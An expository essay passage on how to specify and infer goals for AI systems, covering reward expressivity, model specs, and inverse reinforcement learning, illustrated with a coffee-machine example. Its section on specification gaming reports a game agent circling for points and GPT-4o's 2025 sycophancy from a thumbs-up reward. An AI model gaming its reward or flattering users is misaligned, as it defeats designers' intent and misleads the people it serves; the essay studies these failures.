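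Someone could also object that the engineer needs only one of the two good policies. If Ana is content with coffee twice a day, a reward for pouring coffee is enough. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) accept that for any fixed policy, some reward makes it optimal. But they reply that a machine seldom finds the optimal policy in a complicated world, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. Also, an engineer who already knows the right action in every state has little need to specify a goal.

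### Trade-offs, risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate therefore ask which *rankings* of policies a reward can express. They find three large families of goals for which a reward can express almost none of these rankings.

The first involves several objectives at once. Ana's flatmate drinks only tea, and the machine makes one shared pot each morning. Ana scores 1 when it makes coffee, the flatmate scores 1 when it makes tea, and the goal is to make the smaller of their two expected totals as large as possible. Tossing a fair coin each morning achieves this. Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward can reproduce a rule for combining objectives only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum of them. With equal weights, every policy ties, including coffee every day, and with unequal weights, the best policy gives the same person their drink every morning. Except in trivial cases, a single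 reward also cannot reproduce rules that put one objective strictly before another, or that pursue one only after the other has reached a threshold.

Bowling and colleagues trace the trouble with thresholds to the axioms. Suppose Ana's doctor allows her an average of one cup of coffee a day, and she wants as much as possible within that limit. She then prefers one cup for certain to two cups for certain, because two would break the limit. If each option is mixed with an even chance of no coffee, the first averages half a cup and the second averages one. She now prefers the second, because it gives her more coffee and is within the limit. This reversal violates the independence axiom. A defender of the axioms can reply that the doctor should care about what Ana drinks, not about an average over drinks she might have had. But engineers often set limits on averages, and they don't usually think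 this is irrational.

Rewards for each step also cannot capture some attitudes to risk. Many people would take a certain 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, though the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this with a utility that rises ever more slowly, such as the square root, which gives the certain 5 a utility of about 2.24 and the gamble an average of about 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that no adjustment to the reward for each step can make the total equal the square root of the old total. Their proof holds for discount factors of 0.5 or more, which covers nearly all practical cases. If a new reward ranks all conceivable histories in the same order as the old one, its total is just the old total rescaled and shifted. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the machine has already gained, which a reward for the latest step does not reflect.

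The last family, called modal tasks, concerns what could happen. "Never leave Ana unable to have coffee" is one, because the machine can break it even on a morning when she doesn't want any. For a particular kitchen, the engineer can list the states from which coffee is still possible and penalise all the others. But the list depends on how the kitchen works, and no single reward expresses the instruction in every kitchen. Such instructions are attractive for safety. A machine trained in a simulation that understates the dangers will do better if it avoids states close to an accident than if it avoids only the accident itself.

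Researchers have built richer languages for these goals. One uses a *reward machine*, a small automaton that tracks which stage a task has reached and changes the reward accordingly. It could record what Ana drank in the morning. Another uses several rewards without combining them into one. For Ana's stomach, one score could count morning coffees minus afternoon coffees, and a second could count the reverse. A policy would be acceptable if neither score fell below zero. Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that, for any set of deterministic policies, there is a set of rewards of this kind that characterises it.

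*Linear temporal logic* builds formulas from ordinary logical connectives and operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Ana's rule becomes "always coffee, or always tea". Each formula is true or false of a whole history, and a policy's score is the probability that the formula is true. The notation is concise, but it doesn't distinguish one mixed day from a hundred, since either makes the formula false. It also describes only what actually happens, so it can't express the instruction about keeping coffee available. Skalse and Abate note that a related system, computation tree logic, can express many statements about what is possible.

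*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying a goal by the policy rankings each can produce. Reward machines and linear temporal logic are among five that can each express a task the other four cannot. A few very general formalisms can express everything the less general ones can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimise them in general. An engineer therefore needs some idea of the goal before choosing a formalism to write it in.

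### When the score is wrong

Often a suitable reward exists, but the engineer writes a different one. Researchers call it *specification gaming* when a machine does well on the written objective but defeats the intended purpose. In a well-known case from 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a program that had learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. A player is supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The program found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the course, the program scored about 20% more than human players on average.

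In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. The updated model was excessively flattering and agreeable. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) recounts that OpenAI attributed the change to attempts to make better use of feedback, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. People often approve of answers that flatter them, so a machine can earn that reward without helping them.

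The score was high in both cases, so no one could have found the fault by looking at it. People had to compare the behaviour with some other statement of what the designers wanted. Common knowledge about races was enough for the boat race. For GPT-4o, OpenAI had published a document that discouraged sycophancy, and the model's behaviour contradicted it.

### Goals in prose

Several AI companies now write such documents. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its model Claude. Anthropic uses the text in training and treats it as the final authority on Claude's intended character, so all its other guidance should be consistent with it. It wrote the document mainly for Claude, and uses words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts. In its announcement, *Claude's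 new constitution* (2026), the company says that it also explains the reasons for its intentions.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company calls "our formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). "Formal" here means official, not mathematical. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to exercise judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The current version, dated 29 October 2026, therefore starts from five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it also sets out a chain of command for conflicting instructions and explains how earlier conversations and memories should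 inform the model's view of what a person wants.

Prose can easily express goals that a reward function can't. An engineer could write for Ana's machine: "Help Ana keep the resolutions she makes in the evening, but make coffee if she insists, and never leave her unable to have it." That sentence contains a priority, an exception and a modal condition. The engineer can also add Ana's reasons for quitting, and a capable language model can apply them to drinks the text doesn't mention.

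But the sentence doesn't define "insists", so it is unclear whether pressing the button twice is enough. It also doesn't rank policies, so there is no fact about how much worse one unwanted reminder is than one broken resolution. Whoever reads the text has to decide, and in training the reader is often another model. To train on the document at all, a company has to turn it into examples or scores, which raises the questions about rewards again.

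Worked examples can narrow the range of readings only if they address cases that are in doubt. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. In *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) found little independent guidance on writing model specs, and their own guidance lists eight open problems.

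Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as described. OpenAI says its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

Ahmed and colleagues tried to measure the gap. They divided three documents into 118 statements: OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, Anthropic's 2023 constitution and Google's rules for its Sparrow chatbot. For each statement, GPT-4.1 invented test situations and wrote matching prompts, and the researchers kept 20 prompts per statement, or 2,360 in all. Sixteen models from six developers answered the prompts. Three of them, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, then judged, yes or no, whether each answer complied with the statement, so they graded their own answers as well as those of other models.

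Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied with Anthropic's document 84% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash complied with Google's document 64% of the time. For GPT-4.1 on OpenAI's document, the paper gives 79% in one place and 74% in another. The older GPT-4o did better than GPT-4.1, and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The researchers chose prompts to draw out both good and bad answers, so these figures are not failure rates in ordinary use. They also concern older models and documents. The audit is still useful as a test of prose as a standard. One of OpenAI's statements, that refusals should be about a sentence long and never preachy, was easy to judge. Another, that the model should try to prevent imminent harm, was worded in a way that led judges to fail answers that followed its intent. Gemini 2.0 Flash was a fairly lenient judge, and GPT-4.1 was harsher.

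Ahmed and colleagues consider it a minimum requirement that a company's model satisfy the company's own document, as judged by the company's own model. This tests consistency. If both models misread "insists" in the same way, Ana's machine could get full marks and still ignore her.

### Purpose as a layer above goals

Roboticists have tried to give purpose a formal structure while keeping the generality of a prose definition. *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) starts from robots that explore without an assigned task, rewarded for novelty, surprise or growing competence. Such a robot can spend its time on skills nobody needs, or look through someone's bag because the contents are new to it. Baldassarre and colleagues want to direct this exploration with an intended *purpose*, which is what a designer or user wants from the robot.

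The robot represents the purpose internally as a *desire*. Some desires are *needs*, which a designer builds in, such as keeping the battery charged. Others are *missions*, which the robot learns from a user, such as sorting fruit into different containers. Purposes and desires don't depend on a particular setting, but *goals* do. For the fruit-sorting mission, the goals in one room might be to put bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case, and in another to put apples in a pot and pears on a plate.

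The framework builds on Markov decision processes and expresses these relations as mappings between sets. One mapping takes the robot's observations to points in a space of desires, so quite different scenes can satisfy the same desire. In the framework, a desire is aligned with a purpose if the two correspond to the same state of the world in every setting, which Baldassarre and colleagues call triangular alignment.

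This definition is closer than a reward function to what the engineer wants to say about Ana's machine. Its mission would be the same at home and in a holiday flat with no coffee maker, and only its goals would differ. The definition also separates two ways the machine could fail, by having the wrong mission or by having the right one and picking the wrong state to pursue. But it assumes that the purpose determines definite states in each setting, and Ana's doesn't as long as she wants one thing in the evening and another in the morning.

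The definition also does not provide a method. Baldassarre and colleagues list as open problems how to give a robot desires that match people's purposes, how to find the goals that serve a desire in a new setting, and how to choose between competing desires. They expect a robot to learn its missions by interacting with the user, guided by a criterion the designer has built in, so the designer still has to write by hand what counts as having understood the user.

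## Inferring the goal from behaviour

An engineer who can't write down what Ana wants might have the machine infer it by watching her. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), a problem that Russell posed in 1998, looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that collects a lot of a given reward. Arora and Doshi (2018), who surveyed the field, describe IRL as modelling another agent's preferences from its observed behaviour, which makes it related to revealed preference in economics.

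Many rewards usually explain the same behaviour, partly because nobody knows how carefully or consistently Ana chooses. But a good deal of ambiguity would remain even if the engineer did know this, down to the amount of noise in her choices, and had an unlimited record of what she does.

### Which rewards fit

IRL needs the states Ana can be in, the actions open to her, the rule for how her actions change the state, her discount factor, and her behaviour. The behaviour may be her whole policy or only a record of the paths she took, which doesn't include what she would do in states she never visited. IRL also needs a *choice model*, an assumption about how her behaviour depends on her reward. The simplest is that she always acts optimally.

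Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards fit a policy under that assumption. For rewards that depend only on the state, their condition is

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

R lists the reward of each state. P_π is a table of where Ana's actions lead from each state, and P_a is the same table for someone who always takes action a. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives V, the discounted total reward she collects from each state onwards if she keeps acting as she does. The condition therefore requires that, in every state, her action leads to states with at least as high an average V as any other action would.

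Suppose Ana is in either the hall or the kitchen, and at each step she can stay or move to the other room. Her discount factor is 0.9. She goes from the hall to the kitchen and stays there, so V(kitchen) = 10R(kitchen) and V(hall) = R(hall) + 9R(kitchen). In either room, the action she takes leads to the kitchen and the alternative leads to the hall. Her behaviour is therefore optimal if and only if V(kitchen) ≥ V(hall), which simplifies to R(kitchen) ≥ R(hall).

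A reward of 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall satisfies this condition, but so does 0 for the kitchen and −5 for the hall. She may like the kitchen, or she may be avoiding the hall. A reward of zero everywhere also fits, because the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0 whatever she does, so she may not care where she goes.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) points out that observing more optimal behaviour never rules out the zero reward. An indifferent person may happen to act exactly like someone who cares, so an algorithm that always recognises indifference would also misread some people who do care.

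### Choosing one reward

To avoid such empty answers, Ng and Russell proposed choosing a reward under which Ana's actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin. In each state, the engineer subtracts the value of the next best action from the value of Ana's. The engineer then chooses the reward that maximises the sum of these margins minus λ times the total size of the rewards. This penalty favours rewards that are zero in many states. The engineer also has to cap the rewards, because otherwise doubling them would always double the margins.

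In the two-room example, the margin in each room is R(kitchen) − R(hall). If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, any λ below 2 gives the kitchen a reward of 1 and the hall a reward of −1, while any λ above 2 gives both a reward of zero. The engineer's choice of λ therefore determines whether the inferred rewards imply that Ana likes the kitchen as much as she dislikes the hall, or that she cares about neither.

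A later method, maximum-margin planning, requires the demonstrated behaviour to score higher than each alternative, by a margin that grows with the difference between them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) write in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this method has trouble when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than every alternative. This happens often, because people's behaviour is imperfect.

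Ziebart and colleagues instead give every possible path a probability. They describe a path ζ by its feature counts f_ζ, such as miles of motorway or cups of coffee, and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of those counts, θ·f_ζ. Many distributions over paths reproduce the average counts in a person's record. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the greatest entropy, which favours no path beyond what matching the averages requires. When actions have certain outcomes, it is

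P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) adds up exp(θ·f_ζ) over all paths. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely. To fit the model, the engineer looks for the weights θ that make the recorded paths most probable. The slope of the average log-likelihood is the average feature counts in the record minus the average counts that the model predicts.

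Suppose Ana has one cup in the morning and one in the afternoon, and averages 1.6 coffees a day. The only feature is the number of coffees, so there are four paths, with 2, 1, 1 and 0 coffees. One update goes as follows:

1. Start with θ = 0. All four paths have probability 1/4, and the model predicts 1 coffee a day.
2. The slope is 1.6 − 1 = 0.6. With a step size of 1, θ becomes 0.6.
3. The exponentials for the four paths are now 3.32, 1.82, 1.82 and 1, which add up to 7.96. The predicted average rises to (2 × 3.32 + 1.82 + 1.82) / 7.96 = 1.29.

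The next slope is 0.31, which takes θ to 0.91. The updates stop at ln 4, or about 1.39, the same gap between coffee and tea calculated from Ana's ten mornings. In larger problems the number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the predicted counts with a backward and a forward pass through the states instead of listing the paths.

The answer is unique here only because the engineer decided what to count. A single weight on coffees can't represent the upset stomach Ana gets from mixing drinks.

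Ziebart and colleagues tried their method on GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. They modelled the road network with over 300,000 states and described routes by 22 features, including road types, speeds and turns. They then gave the model the start and end of 7,403 trips held out of training. On average, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route. The figure was 75.3% for maximum-margin planning and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route. These scores measure route prediction, so any other weights that predicted the routes equally well would have scored the same, even if they did not match what the drivers cared about.

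Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, keeps a range of candidate rewards instead of choosing one. The engineer gives each candidate a prior probability, multiplies it by the probability of the observed choices under that candidate, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. With β = 1, two candidates for Ana might be that coffee is worth 1.39 more than tea, or that the two are worth the same. Her choices over ten mornings, eight coffees and two teas, have probability 0.8⁸ × 0.2² ≈ 0.0067 under the first candidate and 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098 under the second. If each had a prior probability of 50%, the first now has a probability of 87%.

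A third candidate that adds 100 to both of the first candidate's rewards would predict the same choices, so its probability relative to the first candidate's would stay as it was in the prior. The Bayesian method represents this ambiguity, but observing more mornings of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

Bayesian IRL also typically applies the Boltzmann formula to each action separately, which can give different probabilities from Ziebart and colleagues' model of whole paths. Suppose three equally good routes lead to the same place, and two of them begin with the same turn. The whole-path model gives each route a probability of one third, while the step-by-step model gives one half to the route with its own first turn and one quarter to each of the others. The step-by-step model predicted the taxi routes slightly less well, with its predictions matching the actual routes for 77.3% of the distance.

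### Rewards that predict the same behaviour

A reward is *identifiable* if unlimited data and the stated assumptions determine it uniquely. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out exactly how far IRL falls short of this under three choice models: optimal choice, Boltzmann-rational choice, and maximum causal entropy, a close relative of Ziebart and colleagues' model. For the last two models, which are noisy, they prove that two rewards produce the same behaviour if and only if two kinds of change can transform one into the other.

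One kind is *potential shaping*. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from s to s′. With γ = 0.9, a potential of 10 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall, this adds 9 for entering the kitchen, −1 for each step of staying there, and −10 for leaving. If Ana enters and stays for ever, the additions come to

9 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729 − … = 9 − 9 = 0.

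If she enters the kitchen and leaves at the next step, the extra rewards total 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. They cancel whatever she does, as long as she starts in the hall. If she starts in the kitchen, they total −10 for every course of action, so the ranking of those courses stays the same. Nobody can therefore tell from her movements whether she gets a thrill from entering the kitchen and then finds it slightly tedious, or feels neither. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case, since a potential of −10 in every state adds 1 to the reward at each step.

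The other kind moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Skalse and Abate call it S′-redistribution, after the symbol for the next state. Suppose the coffee button works eight times in ten and jams otherwise, and tea is worth 5 to Ana. If she values coffee at 10 and a jam at 0, pressing the button is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. If she values coffee at 0 and a jam at 40, pressing it is still worth 0.2 × 40 = 8 on average, so she presses it equally often.

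If Ana chose optimally, her behaviour would reveal even less. Someone who takes coffee every morning might value it at 0.01 more than tea or 1,000 more. Ana's occasional teas reveal the size of the gap. Noise also rules out the zero reward, as Kim, Garg and colleagues (2021) observe in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Under a maximum-entropy model, an indifferent person would choose at random, and Ana doesn't.

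### Copying Ana and serving her

Whether the remaining ambiguity does harm depends on what the engineer wants the reward for. Skalse and Abate prove that, under the two noisy models, all the rewards that fit a person's behaviour rank policies in the same order, as long as the machine uses them with the same dynamics and discount factor. Under optimal choice, the rewards that fit still give the same best policies, but they generally rank the others differently.

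A machine meant to imitate an expert doesn't need to identify the expert's exact goal. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave an algorithm that performs nearly as well as an expert, measured by the expert's unknown reward, although it may never recover that reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, a learner that matches the expert's average features earns the same total reward as the expert, whatever the weights are. A self-driving taxi could match Pittsburgh's drivers in this way without determining why they avoid a certain junction.

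A machine that serves Ana has a harder task, because it has to use the reward it learned to make choices she never faced. It can do things she can't, such as repair the coffee button, and it may plan further ahead than she does.

Everything Ana has done is consistent with her valuing coffee at 10 and a jam at 0, and also with her valuing coffee at 0 and a jam at 40. Suppose the engineer repairs the button so that it never jams. Under the first reward, the button is now worth 10 and the machine should press it. Under the second, it is worth nothing and the machine should make tea.

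Even a tiny change can have this effect. Values of −72 for coffee and 328 for a jam also average 8 when the button jams 20% of the time. If the rate falls to 19%, the average drops to 4, and tea becomes the better choice. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if the dynamics differ at all from those in which the machine learned, some pairs of rewards that fit the old behaviour are as far apart as possible under the new dynamics. Distance here tracks the worst loss from optimising one reward instead of the other.

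Nobody values a jammed coffee machine at 328, and the theorem doesn't imply that an algorithm would choose such a reward. But an engineer who rejects it is relying on what people are generally like, not on anything in Ana's behaviour.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping leaves the optimal policies the same in every environment, so it is safe when the dynamics change. But it can change the optimal policies if the discount factor changes. Suppose the machine has learned a reward that includes the kitchen additions of 9, −1 and −10, which cancelled for Ana at γ = 0.9. The table shows their discounted sum when the machine plans with a different discount factor.

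| Course of action from the hall | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Enter the kitchen and leave at the next step | 4 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Enter the kitchen and stay for ever | 8 | 0 | −90 |

A more patient machine would steer Ana away from the kitchen to spare her a loss of 90 that she may never feel, while a less patient one would calculate a bonus for taking her there.

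### Narrowing the set

One remedy is to watch Ana both before and after the button is repaired. With β = 1, she presses the jamming button about 95% of the time, so pressing it must be worth 3 more to her than tea. After the repair she presses it about 99% of the time, so coffee must be worth 5 more than tea. Both observations fit only if a jam is worth 5 less than tea. The engineer now knows all three values up to a constant.

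Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that if a person chooses noisily and has the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, an observer who sees their behaviour in both cases can recover that reward up to a constant.

The kitchen example shows why a second discount factor helps. The additions of 9, −1 and −10 don't affect Ana's behaviour at γ = 0.9. The same would be true at γ = 0.5 only if they also came from some potential at that discount factor. An addition of −1 for each step of staying would need a kitchen potential of 2, since 0.5 × 2 − 2 = −1. But that potential adds only 1 for entering, not 9, so the additions would affect how often Ana goes in. In practice, an engineer can change the kitchen much more easily than Ana's discount factor.

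Amin and Singh let the experimenter design the environments. They separate ambiguity that is only a matter of units, such as writing the rewards 1, 2, 3, 4 as 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1, from ambiguity that a better experiment could remove. In one of their mazes, a person always takes the shortest path to a square x, so the path doesn't show whether another square, y, is also worth something. The experimenter can find out by moving the walls. In one layout, the person gives up on x when it is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which shows how the values of x and y compare.

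Amin and Singh's procedure needs few experiments if the experimenter can impose any dynamics. The experimenter first offers the person choices between pairs of states, many pairs at a time, and halves the number of candidates each round until the best and worst states are found. The experimenter then offers each remaining state against a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the person is nearly indifferent. The same gamble set the utility of Ana's tea at 0.7. With d states and a permitted error of ε, the number of experiments grows as log(d/ε). For 100 states and an error of one hundredth, about 20 experiments are needed.

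They consider such power over somebody's surroundings unrealistic, so they also studied an experimenter who can only build walls in a grid of 100 squares. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Even with the best single maze and settings they tried, the estimated reward for at least one square was typically off by more than 5. They propose instead using a series of mazes, each chosen to rule out as many of the remaining possible rewards as it can. In theory, this needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy.

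These methods assume that the person's reward stays the same between experiments. That may hold for a mouse in a maze, but Ana's tastes can change over twenty rounds, and the experiments themselves may change them.

Sometimes behaviour in one environment is enough to identify the reward. Kim and colleagues prove necessary and sufficient conditions for this when each action has only one possible outcome and people choose by a maximum-entropy model, and they give efficient tests for those conditions. Whether the reward can be identified depends on the environment's dynamics. For example, suppose rewards depend only on the state, and mornings and afternoons strictly alternate. Adding 5 to the reward for every morning doesn't change what Ana does, because she can't get more mornings. If she could sleep through an afternoon, the extra 5 would make her do so more often, and we could infer it from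 her behaviour.

When experiments are impossible, the engineer can add assumptions about what rewards people are likely to have. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) allow the reward to change over time. This makes the ambiguity worse, because the engineer can choose a new potential for every state at every step. They look for the reward that changes least often. Their algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards, extending each period for as long as one unchanging reward can explain the behaviour. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes in polynomial time. With a second method, they look for a reward made from as few features as possible.

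Applied to Ana, the first method would favour an explanation in which her preferences changed once, on the day she resolved to quit, over one in which they change every morning. That is a reasonable guess about most people but a poor one about somebody whose wants vary from day to day, and we can't tell which kind of person Ana is from the record alone.

### People who discount unevenly

So far Ana's rewards have lost the same fraction of their weight with every step of delay. Experiments suggest that people's discounting is closer to *hyperbolic*, in which a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt). With k = 1 the weights are 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, so the first step of delay reduces the weight much more than later ones do.

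*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a person deciding whether to join a gym. Buying a membership is worth −1, exercising −16, the benefits afterwards 30, and going home 0. Values one step in the future are divided by 2, and values two steps in the future by 3. At the start, buying a membership and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

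They define three ways of coping with this. A *resolute* person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A *naïve* person buys the membership, expecting to use it, and then goes home. A *sophisticated* person expects to skip the gym and doesn't buy the membership. With exponential discounting, all three behave alike.

Suppose the engineer knows that the person is naïve, and also knows k and the amount of noise in the person's choices. Many rewards still fit, as before, but now they can disagree about what a consistent planner should do even in the same gym. Compare the original reward with an invented one:

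| | Buy | Exercise | Benefits afterwards | Go home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | −1 | −16 | 30 | 0 |
| Invented reward | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Under both rewards, a naïve person deciding whether to join values buying at 1 and going home at 0, and later values exercising at −1 and going home at 0. The two rewards therefore predict exactly the same choices, noise included. But a machine that plans with γ = 0.9 values exercising at −16 + 0.9 × 30 = 11 under the original reward and at −1 under the invented one. It should therefore get a person with the original reward to exercise and let a person with the invented one go home.

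Skalse and Abate prove that this happens in nearly every environment with a bounded number of steps, unless the machine's discount factor equals the weight the person gives to a reward one step away, here ½. Even if the two match, the problem still occurs in at least one environment, because a single discount factor can't also match the later weights. Skalse and Abate don't settle whether real people are resolute, naïve or sophisticated.

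Suppose Ana resolves in the evening not to drink coffee, then drinks it the next morning. Her behaviour fits two different explanations. She may be giving in to a craving when she would be much better off without coffee, or she may enjoy making resolutions and have nothing to gain by keeping this one.

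## Separating what a person wants from the mistakes they make

When Ana drinks coffee the morning after resolving not to, she may be making a mistake or doing what she wants. To tell which, the engineer has to know how her behaviour depends on her reward, which until now has been supplied by an assumed choice model. The conclusion depends heavily on this model, because her original ten mornings determine only the product of the rationality parameter β and the reward gap between coffee and tea, at about 1.39. If β = 1, coffee is worth 1.39 more to her than tea, but if β = −1, it is worth 1.39 less and she tends to choose what she likes less. Both explanations predict coffee on 80% of mornings, however long she is observed, yet a machine would pour coffee if it accepted the first and tea if it accepted the second.

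Her choices don't rule out the negative value, so an engineer who rejects it, as anyone would, must be relying on something else.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) turned this worry into a theorem. They represent a person as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function with values between −1 and 1. The *planner* p maps any reward function to a policy, so it contains all of the person's reasoning, biases and errors. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer knows π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations that never come up.

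The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. Ana's behaviour therefore places no restriction on her reward.

This ambiguity is worse than the one between liking the kitchen and avoiding the hall. In that case the engineer knew how Ana chooses, and could learn more by changing her surroundings. Without that knowledge, new surroundings don't help, because a planner that ignores the reward can reproduce whatever she does in them too.

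Perhaps the machine could at least hedge. Its *regret* under a reward R is the best total it could have earned minus the total its policy π earns:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R).

Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues that for any policy, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have under any reward. Regret is V*(R) − V(π, R), the difference between the best possible total under a reward R and the total that policy π earns. Every reward R has an opposite, −R, with V(π, −R) = −V(π, R), so the regrets of π under R and −R add up to V*(R) + V*(−R). This sum is the gap between the best and worst totals possible under R, and at least one of the two regrets must be half that gap or more. The largest possible regret equals the widest such gap, so choosing the R with the widest gap gives the bound.

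In Ana's kitchen, the worst the machine can do is pour a drink worth −1 when the other is worth 1, which gives a regret of 2. If it chooses by tossing a coin, its expected regret is at most 1, half the worst case. Because Ana's behaviour is compatible with every reward, the machine cannot guarantee a lower expected regret than this, however long it watches her.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

A planner that ignores the reward memorises Ana's behaviour without explaining it. Scientists usually avoid such explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a thing, and find that preferring simplicity favours planners like this one.

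Any compatible pair already contains Ana's policy, since running p on R produces it. A program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. But a few extra lines turn a program for the policy into any of these three pairs, so they are about as simple as a compatible pair can be:

| Planner | Reward | What Ana wants, on this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Returns her policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing |
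| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Exactly what she does, slips included |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Anything except what she does |

A machine that adopted the greedy explanation would never correct a mistake. If Ana, half asleep, pressed the button for hot water, the machine would infer that she wanted hot water.

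Even if a better measure of simplicity ruled out all three, the pair (−p, −R) would still predict the same behaviour as the true pair (p, R). Here −p is the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its opposite, so the two minus signs cancel. The negated pair needs only a slightly longer program. Ana with β = −1 is an example. A preference for simple explanations would therefore give a machine almost no reason to choose her reward over its exact opposite.

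The problem remains even if we count a program's running time as well as its length, or require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. The equal-complexity requirement would exclude the pairs in the table, but one could still meet it by using the indifferent explanation in some states and the greedy one in the rest.

### What the engineer has to add

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge weaknesses in their argument. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the code for the true pair is "0" and every other pair takes pages. The lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. They therefore limit their claim to languages that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward or negating the reward. Ordinary languages can do this, but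 there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

They also have no formal definition of the pair the engineer is looking for. They call a pair "reasonable" if it agrees with human judgements about who is being rational, and remark that a formal version would probably already solve the problem. So they can only conjecture that reasonable pairs are more complex than the ones in the table. As support, they cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner would have to get the size of every such effect right. If the conjecture is false, preferring simpler pairs might rule out the ones in the table, but it would not rule out the twin.

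The theorem also applies only to behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a hand that only four tens could beat. Bob has been betting as if he had them, and she calls. She may want his money and have concluded from the cards that he is probably bluffing. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his manner that he isn't bluffing. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. Someone who could read the program Alice was running could tell them apart if its variables meant what their names suggested, but the variables in a human brain have no names.

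Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the engineer has to add *normative assumptions*, which observation can't supply, about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has instead proposed using a suitable measure of intelligence to recover the goal from behaviour. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share some normative assumptions. One, which hardly anybody would dispute, is that β is positive.

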